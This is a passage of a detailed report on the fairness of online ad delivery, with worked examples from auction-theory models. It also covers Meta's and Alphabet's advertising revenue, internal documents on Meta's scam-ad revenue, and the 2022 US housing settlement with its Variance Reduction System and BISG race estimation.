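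Here v is the bid, F(v) is the chance that this advertiser would bid v or less, and f(v) is the probability density at v. If a retailer's bids are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 4 cents, and an employer's anywhere from 0 to 3 cents, the formula becomes 2v − 4 for the retailer and 2v − 3 for the employer. A retailer's bid of 3.2 cents counts as 2.4, and an employer's bid of 2.8 cents counts as 2.6, so the employer wins with the lower bid. Handicapping the stronger bidder raises revenue because that bidder has to pay more to be sure of winning.

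Celis and colleagues prove that the best way to meet the audience limits is to add a fixed amount to each advertiser's adjusted bid for each group. For instance, an employer's bid of 2.6 cents for a woman has an adjusted value of 2.2 cents and loses to the retailer's 2.4. If the platform adds 0.3 cents to the employer's adjusted bids for women, this bid rises to 2.5 cents and wins. An algorithm searches for the additions that meet the limits at the lowest cost.

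The researchers tested the auction on about 20 million bids that 10,475 advertisers placed on Yahoo's search ads in 2002 and 2003. The data didn't include users' gender or race, so they treated pairs of related search terms as if they were two groups of people. They used 3,282 pairs on which ordinary auctions had given some advertisers very uneven coverage. Requiring each advertiser to win both terms equally often reduced revenue by less than 5% and barely changed the total number of slots advertisers won.

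Showing ads evenly to men and women may reduce platform revenue only slightly, because an auction can turn small differences in bids into large differences in audience. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.01 for men and $0.99 for women, while another bids $1.00 for everyone. The first wins all the men and the second wins all the women, yet splitting both groups evenly between them would cost the platform less than 1% of its revenue. An even split would cost more if advertisers valued the groups very differently, and search terms from 2002 are weak evidence of how much today's retailers prefer women to men.

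### Changing the advertiser's bids

In *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, Nasr and Tschantz (2019) keep the auction rules fixed and study how an employer should bid to reach a gender-balanced audience. They assume a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The employer limits how far the number of men it reaches may differ from the number of women at any point.

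In one of their examples, the limit is one. The employer values every viewer at 20, while rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. A woman arrives, followed by two men. If the employer bids 20 each time, it loses the woman and wins the first man for a profit of 15, but the limit forces it to pass up the second man. If it instead bids 22 for the woman, it pays 21 and loses 1, but it can then win both men. Its total profit is 29, 1 less than it would earn without the limit.

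The best bid is therefore

value of this viewer + d × (future profit after winning − future profit after losing)

where d discounts the future. The limit can also lead the employer to bid less than a viewer is worth. If it can win only one more man, and expects several to arrive, it may hold out for a cheap one.

Overbidding benefits the platform. If the employer would otherwise have been the second-highest bidder for the woman, the three slots bring in 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 without the limit and 21 + 5 + 5 = 31 with it. In simulations based on the Yahoo bids and on artificial data, platform revenue usually didn't fall when one advertiser had such a limit, and the largest loss was 0.7%. Revenue on the Yahoo data rose as more advertisers adopted limits.

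The Yahoo simulations drew rival bids for men and women from the same data, so they contained no competitive spillover. Women were more expensive to reach only in the artificial data, where the employer struggled most when women were also rare. The strategy also requires an advertiser to know each viewer's gender and bid accordingly. Meta's rules don't allow this for job ads, so Meta would have to run the strategy on the employer's behalf.

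### When the retailer responds too

*Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* lets retailers react, unlike Nasr and Tschantz's simulations. The model has an employer that values all users equally, a retailer that values women more than men, and a platform that collects whatever the two advertisers spend. Each advertiser decides how much to spend on each group and gets a share of that group's ad slots equal to its share of the spending on that group. This roughly describes many auctions, where a larger budget wins more slots but rarely all of them.

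Yuan and colleagues compare three policies for job ads. With no restriction, an employer can spend different amounts on men and women. Under equal treatment, it must spend the same amount per person on both. The third policy adds equal exposure, where the platform promises to raise the employer's bid or budget for women until they see the ad at the same rate as men.

Suppose there are 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with one ad slot each. A slot is worth 3 cents to the employer for either sex, and to the retailer it is worth 4 cents for a woman and 1 cent for a man. The paper's formulas give these results, rounded to the nearest dollar or percent:

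| | No restriction | Equal treatment | Equal treatment and equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's spending on women | $73 | $61 | $74 |
| Employer's spending on men | $56 | $61 | $74 |
| Retailer's spending on women | $98 | $95 | $62 |
| Retailer's spending on men | $19 | $17 | $62 |
| Women who see the job ad | 43% | 39% | 55% |
| Men who see the job ad | 75% | 78% | 55% |
| Platform's revenue | $246 | $235 | $273 |
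| Employer's profit | $224 | $230 | $179 |
| Retailer's profit | $137 | $153 | $103 |

Equal treatment widens the gap here. With no restriction, the employer spends more on women than on men because the retailer competes more strongly for women. Equal treatment forbids this, so the employer moves money from women to men. The retailer then spends less on both groups, because it needs less money to beat the employer for women and is less likely to win men. Competition weakens, and the platform loses about 5% of its revenue.

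Equal treatment backfires only if the employer values a slot at more than the square root of the product of the retailer's two values, which here is √(4 × 1) = 2 cents. An employer with a lower value would, if free to choose, spend more on men because they are cheaper to win, so equal treatment moves its money toward women. If a slot is worth 1.5 cents to the employer, equal treatment shrinks the gap from 33 points to 29 and raises revenue by about 3%.

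Under equal exposure, the retailer can no longer win a larger share of women than of men, because the platform will boost the employer's budget to match any extra spending on women. To keep a good share of the women, the retailer now has to compete for men as well, so it more than triples its spending on men. The employer then faces more competition for men and spends more too. Both advertisers end up treating the two groups alike, and the platform never has to provide the boost.

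Revenue is 11% higher than with no restriction and 16% higher than under equal treatment. The formula for total spending per user shows why:

spending per user = a × b ÷ (a + b)

where a is the employer's value and b is the retailer's. With no restriction, this comes to 1.71 cents for each woman and 0.75 cents for each man, an average of 1.23 cents. With equal exposure, the retailer in effect competes for everyone at its average value of 2.5 cents, and spending is 1.36 cents per user. Spending is highest when the two advertisers are closely matched. In this model, the equal exposure policy never brings in less than having no restriction.

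About 1,170 more women and 2,050 fewer men see the job ad, so its total audience shrinks. This is partly leveling down, but women gain access, unlike in the simulations where the ad vanished.

### Why the models disagree about revenue

There is a simple argument that fairness can't increase revenue. A platform free to choose any way of selling ads will choose the most profitable one. A fairness rule removes some of the options, so the best remaining one can't be more profitable. Celis and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they note that their fair auction can at most equal the revenue of the unrestricted one.

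The argument is correct, but it depends on the platform already using the most profitable method. Celis and colleagues compare their fair auction with Myerson's, which already handicaps strong bidders to make them pay more. Yuan and colleagues compare theirs with a market where the platform makes no such adjustment. The promise to boost the employer then has some of the same effect as Myerson's auction, so revenue rises. Fairness can therefore raise revenue only if the platform was earning less than it could. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how much more, if anything, those companies could earn.

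The models also study different causes of skew. In the model by Yuan and colleagues, women are exactly as valuable to the employer as men, so all the skew comes from competitive spillover. Baumann and colleagues' estimate of a cost of up to about 4% comes from a scenario in which women click less. Making a retailer compete harder wouldn't make uninterested people click. The two results are compatible, and the claim that fairness increases platform revenue has no direct support where skew comes from relevance optimization.

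Finally, the result depends on advertisers having more money to spend. When advertisers spend their full budgets with or without a fairness rule, as they almost always did in the random markets of Peysakhovich and colleagues, the rule changes who gets which slots, but the platform earns about the same. Many real campaigns have fixed budgets in the short run, though advertisers can raise or cut them later.

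### Who pays, and whether they would stay

In the example, the platform gains $26 compared with no restriction, while the employer loses $45 and the retailer loses $34. The formulas imply that both advertisers lose in every version of the model where the retailer values the two groups differently. Their combined loss exceeds the platform's gain because the rule also gives slots to advertisers that value them less. The retailer, for instance, loses slots shown to women, which are worth 4 cents each to it, and gets slots shown to men, which are worth 1 cent each.

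The model doesn't support the subheading "Everyone Benefits" in INFORMS's *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. Turner (2026), in *Digital platforms benefit from enacting fair-advertising policies, says Harbert researcher*, a news article from Yuan's university, more carefully notes that advertisers may pay more and that the effect on consumers depends on whether the aim is to reach more people in total or more of a particular group.

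If fairness makes advertising less profitable, some advertisers may leave, but the model does not include this possibility. Its advertisers have no other platform to go to and no costs besides the ads, so they always earn something by staying. If the retailer could earn $110 elsewhere, it would leave under the equal exposure policy, and the employer would then have no rival to push up its spending.

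Peysakhovich and colleagues show that a parity rule's effect on revenue can reverse when advertisers leave the platform. In their example, a rule meant to help people see job ads leads job advertisers to withdraw and cuts the platform's income. The remaining advertisers get 50% more value from their ads for the same money.

They describe parity as a tax on the employer's purchases from the group it already reaches, combined with an equal subsidy for the group it doesn't. The employer withdraws when the subsidy isn't enough to make the balanced package worth buying. The random markets in which this never happened had only 8 advertisers and 10 ad slots, and the researchers drew every advertiser's value for every slot from the same range. They acknowledge that this is why almost everyone kept spending, and that other patterns of value might give different results. An employer with a strong preference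 for one group would be more likely to leave than one that values both groups equally.

The subsidy for a minimum level of exposure, which did better in the random markets, mostly came at the expense of other advertisers. It can still hurt an employer that mainly wants to reach other users, because the advertisers that lose the subsidized slots then compete for the remaining ones.

The platform could set the taxes and subsidies without knowing what each slot is worth to advertisers, by observing who sees the ads, adjusting the prices and repeating. In simulations, the average outcome came close to the target within 50 rounds.

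### Why platforms haven't adopted it unprompted

If equal exposure raises revenue, platforms should want it without a law. They may not have adopted it because they expect it to lower revenue. An early 2021 version of *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* describes its finding as contrary to the "conventional wisdom" that a platform loses money by artificially raising an advertiser's bid. Nasr and Tschantz suggest that Google may see any change to its auction as a threat to profits, because in theory second-price auctions are the best choice in certain settings. They expect platforms to be more willing to adjust the bids of advertisers who opt in, because those advertisers would bear the cost.

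Caution may also be sensible because nobody has tested the prediction. Yuan told Turner that one advantage of the model is that it requires no data, so researchers can study policies that no platform has tried. Without data, however, the 11% gain in the example depends entirely on the assumed behavior and on numbers chosen for illustration.

The retailer's response is the most doubtful part of the model. The model has a single retailer, which understands that the platform will match its spending on women and so stops trying to outspend the employer for them. A real platform has many retailers, each with little influence on the size of the boost, and many leave their bidding to software. If both advertisers in the example kept spending as they did under equal treatment, the platform would have to add about $282 to the employer's budget for women, which is more than its total revenue of $235.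 The retailer would pay the same as before to reach about a third as many women, and would probably complain or leave.

The gain might also be too small to be worth pursuing. If opportunity ads competed in 5% of auctions, as in the earlier invented example, an 11% increase in revenue from those auctions would add only about 0.5% to total auction revenue. To get it, the platform would have to estimate users' gender or race, take on the legal risk of treating groups differently, and annoy retailers, which may be much larger customers than employers.

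INFORMS attributes the wide use of equal treatment to regulatory pressure. In the model, equal treatment is the policy that can reduce both fairness and revenue. Yuan doesn't expect self-interest to be enough for equal exposure either, and told Turner that fair advertising "should be a standard practice supported by regulation".

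## What company accounts and internal documents show about incentives

Advertising brings in almost all of Meta's revenue and most of Google's. Meta reported $196.2 billion in advertising revenue for 2025. It took in $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026).

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from online advertising, according to the *Risk Factors* section of its annual report for that year. Verdict's *Alphabet Q4 2025 results* puts total revenue at $402.8 billion, so advertising brought in more than $280 billion. The table adds Alphabet's figures for 2024 and its fourth-quarter figures from James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*.

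| Company | Period | Advertising revenue | Total revenue | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | $196.2 billion | $201.0 billion | 97.6% |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $63.1 billion | $64.6 billion | 97.6% |
| Alphabet | 2024 | $264.6 billion | $350.0 billion | 75.6% |
| Alphabet | 2025 | Over $280 billion | $402.8 billion | Over 70% |
| Alphabet | Fourth quarter of 2025 | $82.3 billion | $113.8 billion | 72.3% |

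Advertising's share of Alphabet's revenue is falling because the company's cloud computing business is growing faster. Cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Search and related services still brought in $63.4 billion, half of the company's revenue, and that figure excludes ads on YouTube and on other companies' websites.

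In the earlier invented example, a 4% loss in the auctions with opportunity ads came to 0.2% of all auction revenue. For Meta in 2025, 0.2% of advertising revenue would be about $390 million, a large sum but less than half a percent of the company's $83.3 billion operating profit.

### How predictions become revenue

Advertisers pay Meta either per impression or per action, such as a click. The choice affects who first bears the cost when an ad is shown to people who are less likely to respond.

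Suppose an employer pays $2.00 a click and the platform shows its ad 10,000 times to men, who click 2% of the time. The ad gets 200 clicks and the platform earns $400. If the platform instead gives half of those impressions to women, who click 1.5% of the time, the ad gets 175 clicks and the platform earns $350. The platform could still collect $400 by showing the ad about 1,430 more times, but it would have to take those slots from other advertisers. If the employer had instead paid $400 for the 10,000 impressions, the platform would lose nothing at first, but the employer would pay about $2.29 a click instead of $2.00 and might spend less next time.

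Better predictions get advertisers more results for their money, which encourages them to spend more and bid against each other for the same slots. Meta's advertising revenue grew by 33% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, with 19% more impressions and a 12% higher average price per ad. Meta attributed the higher price to exchange rates and to stronger demand, which it believed came mostly from improvements in its targeting and measurement tools.

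*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's search and related ads rose 8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that the average price of a click rose 4%. Alphabet lists changes in ad delivery and policy among the factors that can affect these numbers. A change to delivery is therefore a commercial decision for both companies, even when engineers make it for another reason.

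### What less personalization has cost

The closest public estimate of what weaker predictions cost Meta comes from a change Apple made in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, told investors in February 2022 that the change would reduce Meta's revenue that year by about $10 billion, a little over 8% of its 2021 revenue.

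That estimate is a poor guide to how much revenue fair delivery would cost. Apple's change removed data that Meta used for ads of every kind and made it harder to measure whether an ad had led to a sale. A fairness rule for opportunity ads would apply to a small part of the business, and the platform could keep its data.

Meta offers European users an option to see less personalized ads. In October 2025, it also warned investors that further changes required by the European Commission could significantly reduce its European revenue. Meta agreed to changes and planned to introduce them in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue from European users rose 39% that quarter from a year earlier.

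This shows that a company's warning about revenue is a poor substitute for a measurement. The changes may still have reduced revenue, since exchange rates helped the results, the changes were new, and few people may have chosen the option. Meta tells investors that it can't quantify how much each trend has affected its advertising revenue.

### Revenue from scam ads

Internal documents show in more detail how Meta has weighed harm against revenue. Jeff Horwitz's November 2025 Reuters investigation, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, drew on documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written since 2021.

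According to Reuters, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more.

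Meta also limited how much revenue it could lose through enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, which Reuters calculated was about $135 million. The limit included lost revenue from both scams and legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake.

Another document put revenue from the scam ads with the greatest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, so the limit was about 4% of that. The document also said this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over scam ads.

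Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, but he didn't give a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Meta said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

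According to Reuters, Meta's plans included reducing the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Meta has also publicly acknowledged to investors that its growing enforcement against ads that break its rules reduces its revenue, and that the future effect may be material.

These documents concern fraud and don't measure the cost of fair delivery. There is no evidence that Meta applied the same limit to fairness. Blocking a scam removes a paying advertiser, while spreading a job ad more evenly keeps the advertiser and changes who sees the ad.

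The documents are still useful because they show that even a very small loss can matter inside the company. The 0.2% loss in the invented example sounds negligible, but it would exceed a limit of 0.15%. If managers did judge fairness by such a limit, a finding that it costs only a fraction of a percent might not persuade them to adopt it.

The documents also show that Meta can adjust its auction for reasons other than relevance and measure the effects. Meta charged suspected scammers more, a practice it called "penalty bids", which made it harder for them to win auctions. Stone told Reuters that in the company's tests, reports of scams fell and overall ad revenue fell slightly. Meta could run a similar test of a fairness rule by applying it to a random part of its traffic.

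### Who sees the harmful ads

According to the documents Reuters described, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system treats a click as a sign of interest. Relevance optimization is working as designed here, since someone who falls for one fake investment scheme has a higher estimated action rate for the next.

Other research suggests that older people and members of minority groups are especially likely to see ads that users find problematic, including deceptive ads and clickbait. For their 2023 paper *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues followed 132 Facebook users for three months. They sorted more than 32,000 of the ads these users saw into categories and asked the users what they thought of them.

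Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of the problematic ads, so the researchers concluded that Facebook's delivery system was partly responsible for the pattern. That seems right, but we can't tell from this which part of the system was responsible. Facebook may have predicted that older people would click more. Or other advertisers may bid less for older people, which would let scammers win those slots with low bids. With only 132 people, the study is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is.

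Together with the audits of job ads, this suggests that the same system can show some groups too few helpful ads and too many harmful ones. The two problems need different remedies. Statistical parity for a scam ad would still expose every group to fraud, so the platform has to remove the ad.

### What civil rights auditors told Facebook

Facebook had outside advice about bias well before it changed how it delivers housing ads. In 2018, under pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress, it commissioned a civil rights audit. Laura Murphy, a former director of the ACLU's Washington office, led the audit with lawyers from Relman Colfax. They published their third and final report in July 2020.

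The auditors credited Facebook with carrying out the targeting restrictions from the 2019 settlement but were more critical of its approach to algorithms. Facebook was trying out a tool called Fairness Flow, which lets engineers check whether a model performs worse for some groups than for others, but teams did not have to use it. The auditors said that fairness checks should be mandatory across the company and that Facebook should regularly test its existing models.

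Even if checks of this kind had been mandatory, they would have caught only some skewed delivery. They can detect when a model underestimates women's interest in a job ad, but not when the ad reaches fewer women because other advertisers outbid it for them (competitive spillover).

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company wouldn't make every change the auditors wanted but would adopt more of their proposals. Facebook hired a vice president for civil rights in early 2021. Meta didn't launch the Variance Reduction System until January 2023, after settling with the US government.

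The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that legal pressure mattered more than advice. Designing and testing a new delivery system takes time, and Facebook had already promised in 2019 to study its algorithms for bias. The auditors also didn't estimate what fairer delivery would cost, so their report can't show whether revenue was the obstacle.

### Automation moves more choices to the platform

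Since the audit, Meta has taken over more of the decisions that shape an audience. An advertiser who uses all of its automated tools, called Advantage+, sets a goal and a budget, and Meta decides which people to look for, where on its apps to place the ads and how to divide the budget among them. Google's Performance Max similarly distributes an advertiser's budget across search, YouTube and Google's other services.

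Advertisers have quickly adopted fully automated ad tools. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that these tools were handling more than $60 billion of advertising a year. That is a little under a third of Meta's advertising revenue for 2025.

Automation now extends to creating the ads. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to let advertisers create and target whole campaigns with AI by the end of 2026. A business would provide a picture of its product and a budget, and Meta would produce the images and text and choose the audience. Meta already offered a tool that shows people different versions of an ad depending on what each is likely to respond to.

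Paired-ad audits found that pictures strongly affect who sees an ad, so letting software make and choose them matters for skew. When an employer picks a photo of a male lumberjack, someone can question that choice. If software makes ten versions and shows each person the one with the best predicted response, men and women may see different pictures of the same job, and the employer may not know.

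By late 2026, Meta's AI business assistant was also advising advertisers on how to run their campaigns. EconoTimes reported from Meta's results that advertisers who followed its recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions (sales or other results they wanted) at the same cost per conversion. They also increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that didn't.

The two figures can't describe exactly the same ads, since 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion would mean only 5% more spending. Businesses that take advice may also have been planning to grow anyway. But the figures show why Meta wants advertisers to hand over more control.

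Meta's targeting rules for opportunity ads had already left most choices to the delivery system. Automation removes some of the choices advertisers still had, such as where an ad appears. It has one advantage for fairness, because a platform that runs every campaign could correct them all at once.

### What outsiders can't see

Neither Meta nor Google has published an estimate of how much fair delivery costs it. Outsiders can only guess how much revenue a fairness rule would affect, because the companies' accounts don't report revenue from job, housing, credit and education ads separately.

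The accounts also don't show how much each group of users is worth to advertisers. Meta reports average revenue per person, which was $15.66 in the first quarter of 2026, and breaks revenue down by region but not by sex or race. With a breakdown by sex, researchers could check whether ad slots shown to women sell for more, and by how much, instead of inferring it from suggested bids or the results of a single campaign.

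Most of the other missing evidence is in the auction records: the bids, the predicted responses and the runner-up in each auction. A platform could use these to work out how much of an ad's skew came from competition and how much from predictions. It could also compare its predictions with what people did when they saw the ad.

The companies' silence does not show whether fairness costs them a lot or a little, because they have reasons to keep auction experiments private whatever the results. Rivals could learn from the experiments, and plaintiffs could use them in court.

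### The case for relevance

Meta's incentive to predict accurately how people will respond to ads can be compatible with the interests of users and advertisers. People who have to see ads would usually rather see ones that interest them. In October 2025, Meta told investors that its ad models help businesses improve their sales at low cost, and that all businesses would benefit as the models improved.

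Good evidence supports part of this claim. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, by Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, including a Meta researcher, reports experiments with more than 70,000 advertisers. The experiments compared ads that Meta delivered with and without data about what people did on advertisers' own websites. For the median advertiser, gaining one additional customer cost $43.88 with the data and $60.19 without it.

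The researchers also found that losing the data would hurt small advertisers most. A national chain can pay for television ads, market research, and ads shown to many people who will never buy anything, but a dentist with $100 to find a receptionist can't. If a fairness rule makes each application more expensive, the dentist may get too few applicants to fill the job.

This is a serious argument against removing personalization altogether, but it is weaker against a rule that only evens out delivery between groups, because the platform could still look for the men and the women most likely to apply. The experiments tested what happens when a platform loses data and did not test a requirement to balance an audience.

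Advertisers and users can also want different things from relevance. A click earns the platform money and may bring the advertiser a customer, but it doesn't show that the ad helped the user. When relevance is measured by clicks, scam ads count as relevant to people who see more of them because they clicked on one before.

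## The 2022 US settlement and its compliance reports

In June 2022, Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing ads in the US and to let a federal court supervise the change for up to four years. The agreement settled a case that began with a government complaint in 2018.

### From complaint to settlement

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint on August 13, 2018, that accused Facebook of violating the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered both the targeting options Facebook gave housing advertisers and how it delivered their ads. HUD investigated and charged the company in March 2019, the same month Facebook settled with civil rights groups over targeting.

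Meta chose to have a federal court decide the charge. The government would normally have had 30 days to sue, but the two sides postponed the deadline to negotiate, and the talks lasted about three years. The government filed both the lawsuit and the settlement on June 21, 2022, and the court approved the settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide whether the company's ordinary delivery of housing ads was illegal.

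Imana and colleagues credit the first paired-ad audit, by Ali and colleagues, with helping to show that Meta needed to change its delivery algorithms. HUD had challenged Facebook's ad delivery in 2018, before the audit appeared, but the audit gave the government evidence that the company's own system caused some of the skew.

### What Meta agreed to do

Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054. This was the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case. In 2025, Meta earned that much from advertising about every 18 seconds.

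The other terms mattered more. For housing ads, Meta agreed to:

- stop using Special Ad Audiences by the end of 2022, without bringing back lookalike audiences
- keep the targeting limits from 2019, and give the government 30 days to object to any new targeting option
- build a system to bring each ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity
- pay an independent reviewer to check the results every four months

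The two sides signed the agreement before deciding how well the new system had to work, and they had until December 2022 to set targets. If they had failed, the settlement would have become void and the government could have revived its case. They reached a deal after a short extension of the deadline, and the Variance Reduction System (VRS) took effect for housing ads on January 9, 2023. The deal extended the settlement to June 27, 2026.

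The system covers fewer traits than the Fair Housing Act, which also bans discrimination based on religion, disability, national origin and having children. The lawsuit mentioned all four, and the targeting limits apply to them, but the delivery targets don't. Meta's technical paper on the system attributes this gap to the lack of an established way to measure most of these traits among users and to the privacy problems that collecting the data would raise.

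### How the system measures skew

The system starts from the eligible ratio, which is a group's share of all the ads that eligible users recently saw:

eligible ratio = ads seen by the group's eligible users ÷ ads seen by all eligible users

The eligible ratio is based on every ad the eligible audience saw on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days, so active users carry more weight. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see a housing ad, and last month the men saw an average of 400 ads and the women 600. Women are half of the eligible audience, but their eligible ratio is 60%. The system's target would therefore be to show women 60% of the ad's impressions.

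The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the ad itself:

delivery ratio = the ad's impressions in the group ÷ all the ad's impressions

Variance is the distance between the two sets of ratios. (Statisticians use the same word for something else.)

variance = ½ × the sum of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio| across all groups

If the eligible ratio is 50% for both men and women, but men get 40% of the impressions and women get 60%, the variance is

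½ × (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.50 − 0.60|) = 0.10

A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, once as an extra impression for women and once as a missing one for men.

For race, the system uses four groups. In this invented example, the gaps add up to 20 points, so the variance is again 0.10.

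| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 25% | 18% | 47% | 10% |
| Gap in points | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The same variance can be much worse for a small group than for a large one. If a group makes up 10% of the eligible audience and nobody in it sees the ad, the variance can still be only 0.10. The "other" group also combines Asian Americans, Native Americans and everyone else, so the variance doesn't measure skew between them.

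The measure also uses the advertiser's chosen audience as its standard. Meta argues that this is reasonable because the targeting limits leave housing advertisers little room to choose a skewed audience. But advertisers can still target some uploaded customer lists. If a landlord's list is 80% white and everyone on it is equally active, the system will aim for an audience that is 80% white.

### How the system changes who sees an ad

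The system works by trial and error, in five steps:

1. Before using the system on real ads, Meta trains a model in a simulation of its auctions. The model applies boosts to bids at random and learns which ones reduce variance.
2. When a new housing ad starts running, the system leaves it alone for a set number of impressions, called k.
3. The system counts those impressions by age, sex and estimated race, adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and compares the results with the eligible ratios.
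4. For the next k impressions, it uses the comparison to decide which auctions to adjust the ad's bid in.
5. It then measures again and changes its approach if necessary, repeating this until the ad stops running.

The adjustment multiplies the bid. In the earlier spillover example, an ad with a $2.00 bid had a total value of 0.05 and lost to a rival worth 0.06 whenever the user was a woman. A multiplier of 1.3 would raise the bid to $2.60 and the total value to 2.60 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.062, so the ad would win.

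Meta's paper describes a choice between boosting the bid and leaving it unchanged, while Imana and colleagues say the system adjusts bids up or down. Either method can reduce an overrepresented group's share. Meta notes that boosting a bid doesn't necessarily raise what the advertiser pays, though Imana and colleagues later found that costs did rise.

The system receives a numerical summary of the content and ads a person has interacted with, rather than the person's sex or race. It compares this summary with records of how showing ads to similar people affected variance in the past. If an ad has reached too few women, the system will tend to raise the ad's bid for people who behave like those who helped close similar gaps. Most of the people it raises the bid for will probably be women. Meta acknowledges that the summaries are likely to be somewhat correlated with demographics.

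The system also doesn't distinguish between the causes of skew in an ad's audience. Meta says the causes are too hard to separate, so it designed the system to reduce variance whether it comes from competition, predictions, a burst of traffic or chance. The system can therefore correct competitive spillover, but it also counteracts real differences in interest. In that respect, it enforces something close to statistical parity, except that it counts impressions rather than people, which gives active users more weight.

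Several things limit how well the system works. Boosting a bid for one person may reduce the gap by sex while widening the gap by race. The eligible ratio is only an estimate while the ad is running, because Meta can't know who will log on later. The system also has few chances to learn from small ads. In Meta's example, where k is 15, an ad with 15,000 impressions allows 1,000 rounds of adjustment, but one with 150 allows only 10.

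### The coverage targets

Coverage is the share of housing ads whose variance is below a given limit. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed separate coverage targets for sex and race. Those targets rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the targets for the first and last stages, along with the results that Meta reported for May to August 2024.

| Ads | Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
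|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

By the end of 2023, at least 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of no more than 10% for sex, and at least 81% had to meet the same limit for race. The government said that most housing ads on Meta had more than 1,000 impressions. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions had no target.

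Even under the final targets, nearly a fifth of the larger ads could miss the 10% limit for race. The targets for race were probably lower because the system has to balance four groups and can only estimate who belongs to them.

The letter didn't include coverage figures from before the system started. Meeting a target therefore shows how closely the audience that saw an ad matched its eligible audience, but not how much the system improved that match.

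The settlement's targets applied only to housing ads. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads later in 2023, but the settlement didn't require the reviewer to check them. The system runs only on ads that advertisers label as housing, job or credit ads. Meta also looks for unlabeled ads in these categories, and the settlement required it to report how many housing ads it had missed in samples it checked.

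### Estimating race from names and addresses

Users can report their sex in their profiles, but Meta doesn't keep a record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with how common a surname is in each racial group and adjusts for where the person lives.

Suppose 40% of Americans with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black American is five times as likely as a white American to live in a certain ZIP code area. The estimated chance that someone with that name in that area is Black is then

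(0.4 × 5) ÷ (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1) = 77%

Meta assigns people to a group if the probability that they belong to it is at least 50%. It would therefore count everyone with this name in this area as Black, although about 23% of them are white.

Such errors can make delivery look fairer than it is. If a fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, as in the earlier example, a true share of s appears as 0.2 + 0.6s. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half Black and half white, Black users get 65% of its impressions, and the labels are equally inaccurate for the eligible audience and the audience that sees the ad. The true variance is 0.15, but the measured share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.59, so the measured variance is 0.09 and the ad would pass the 10% test.

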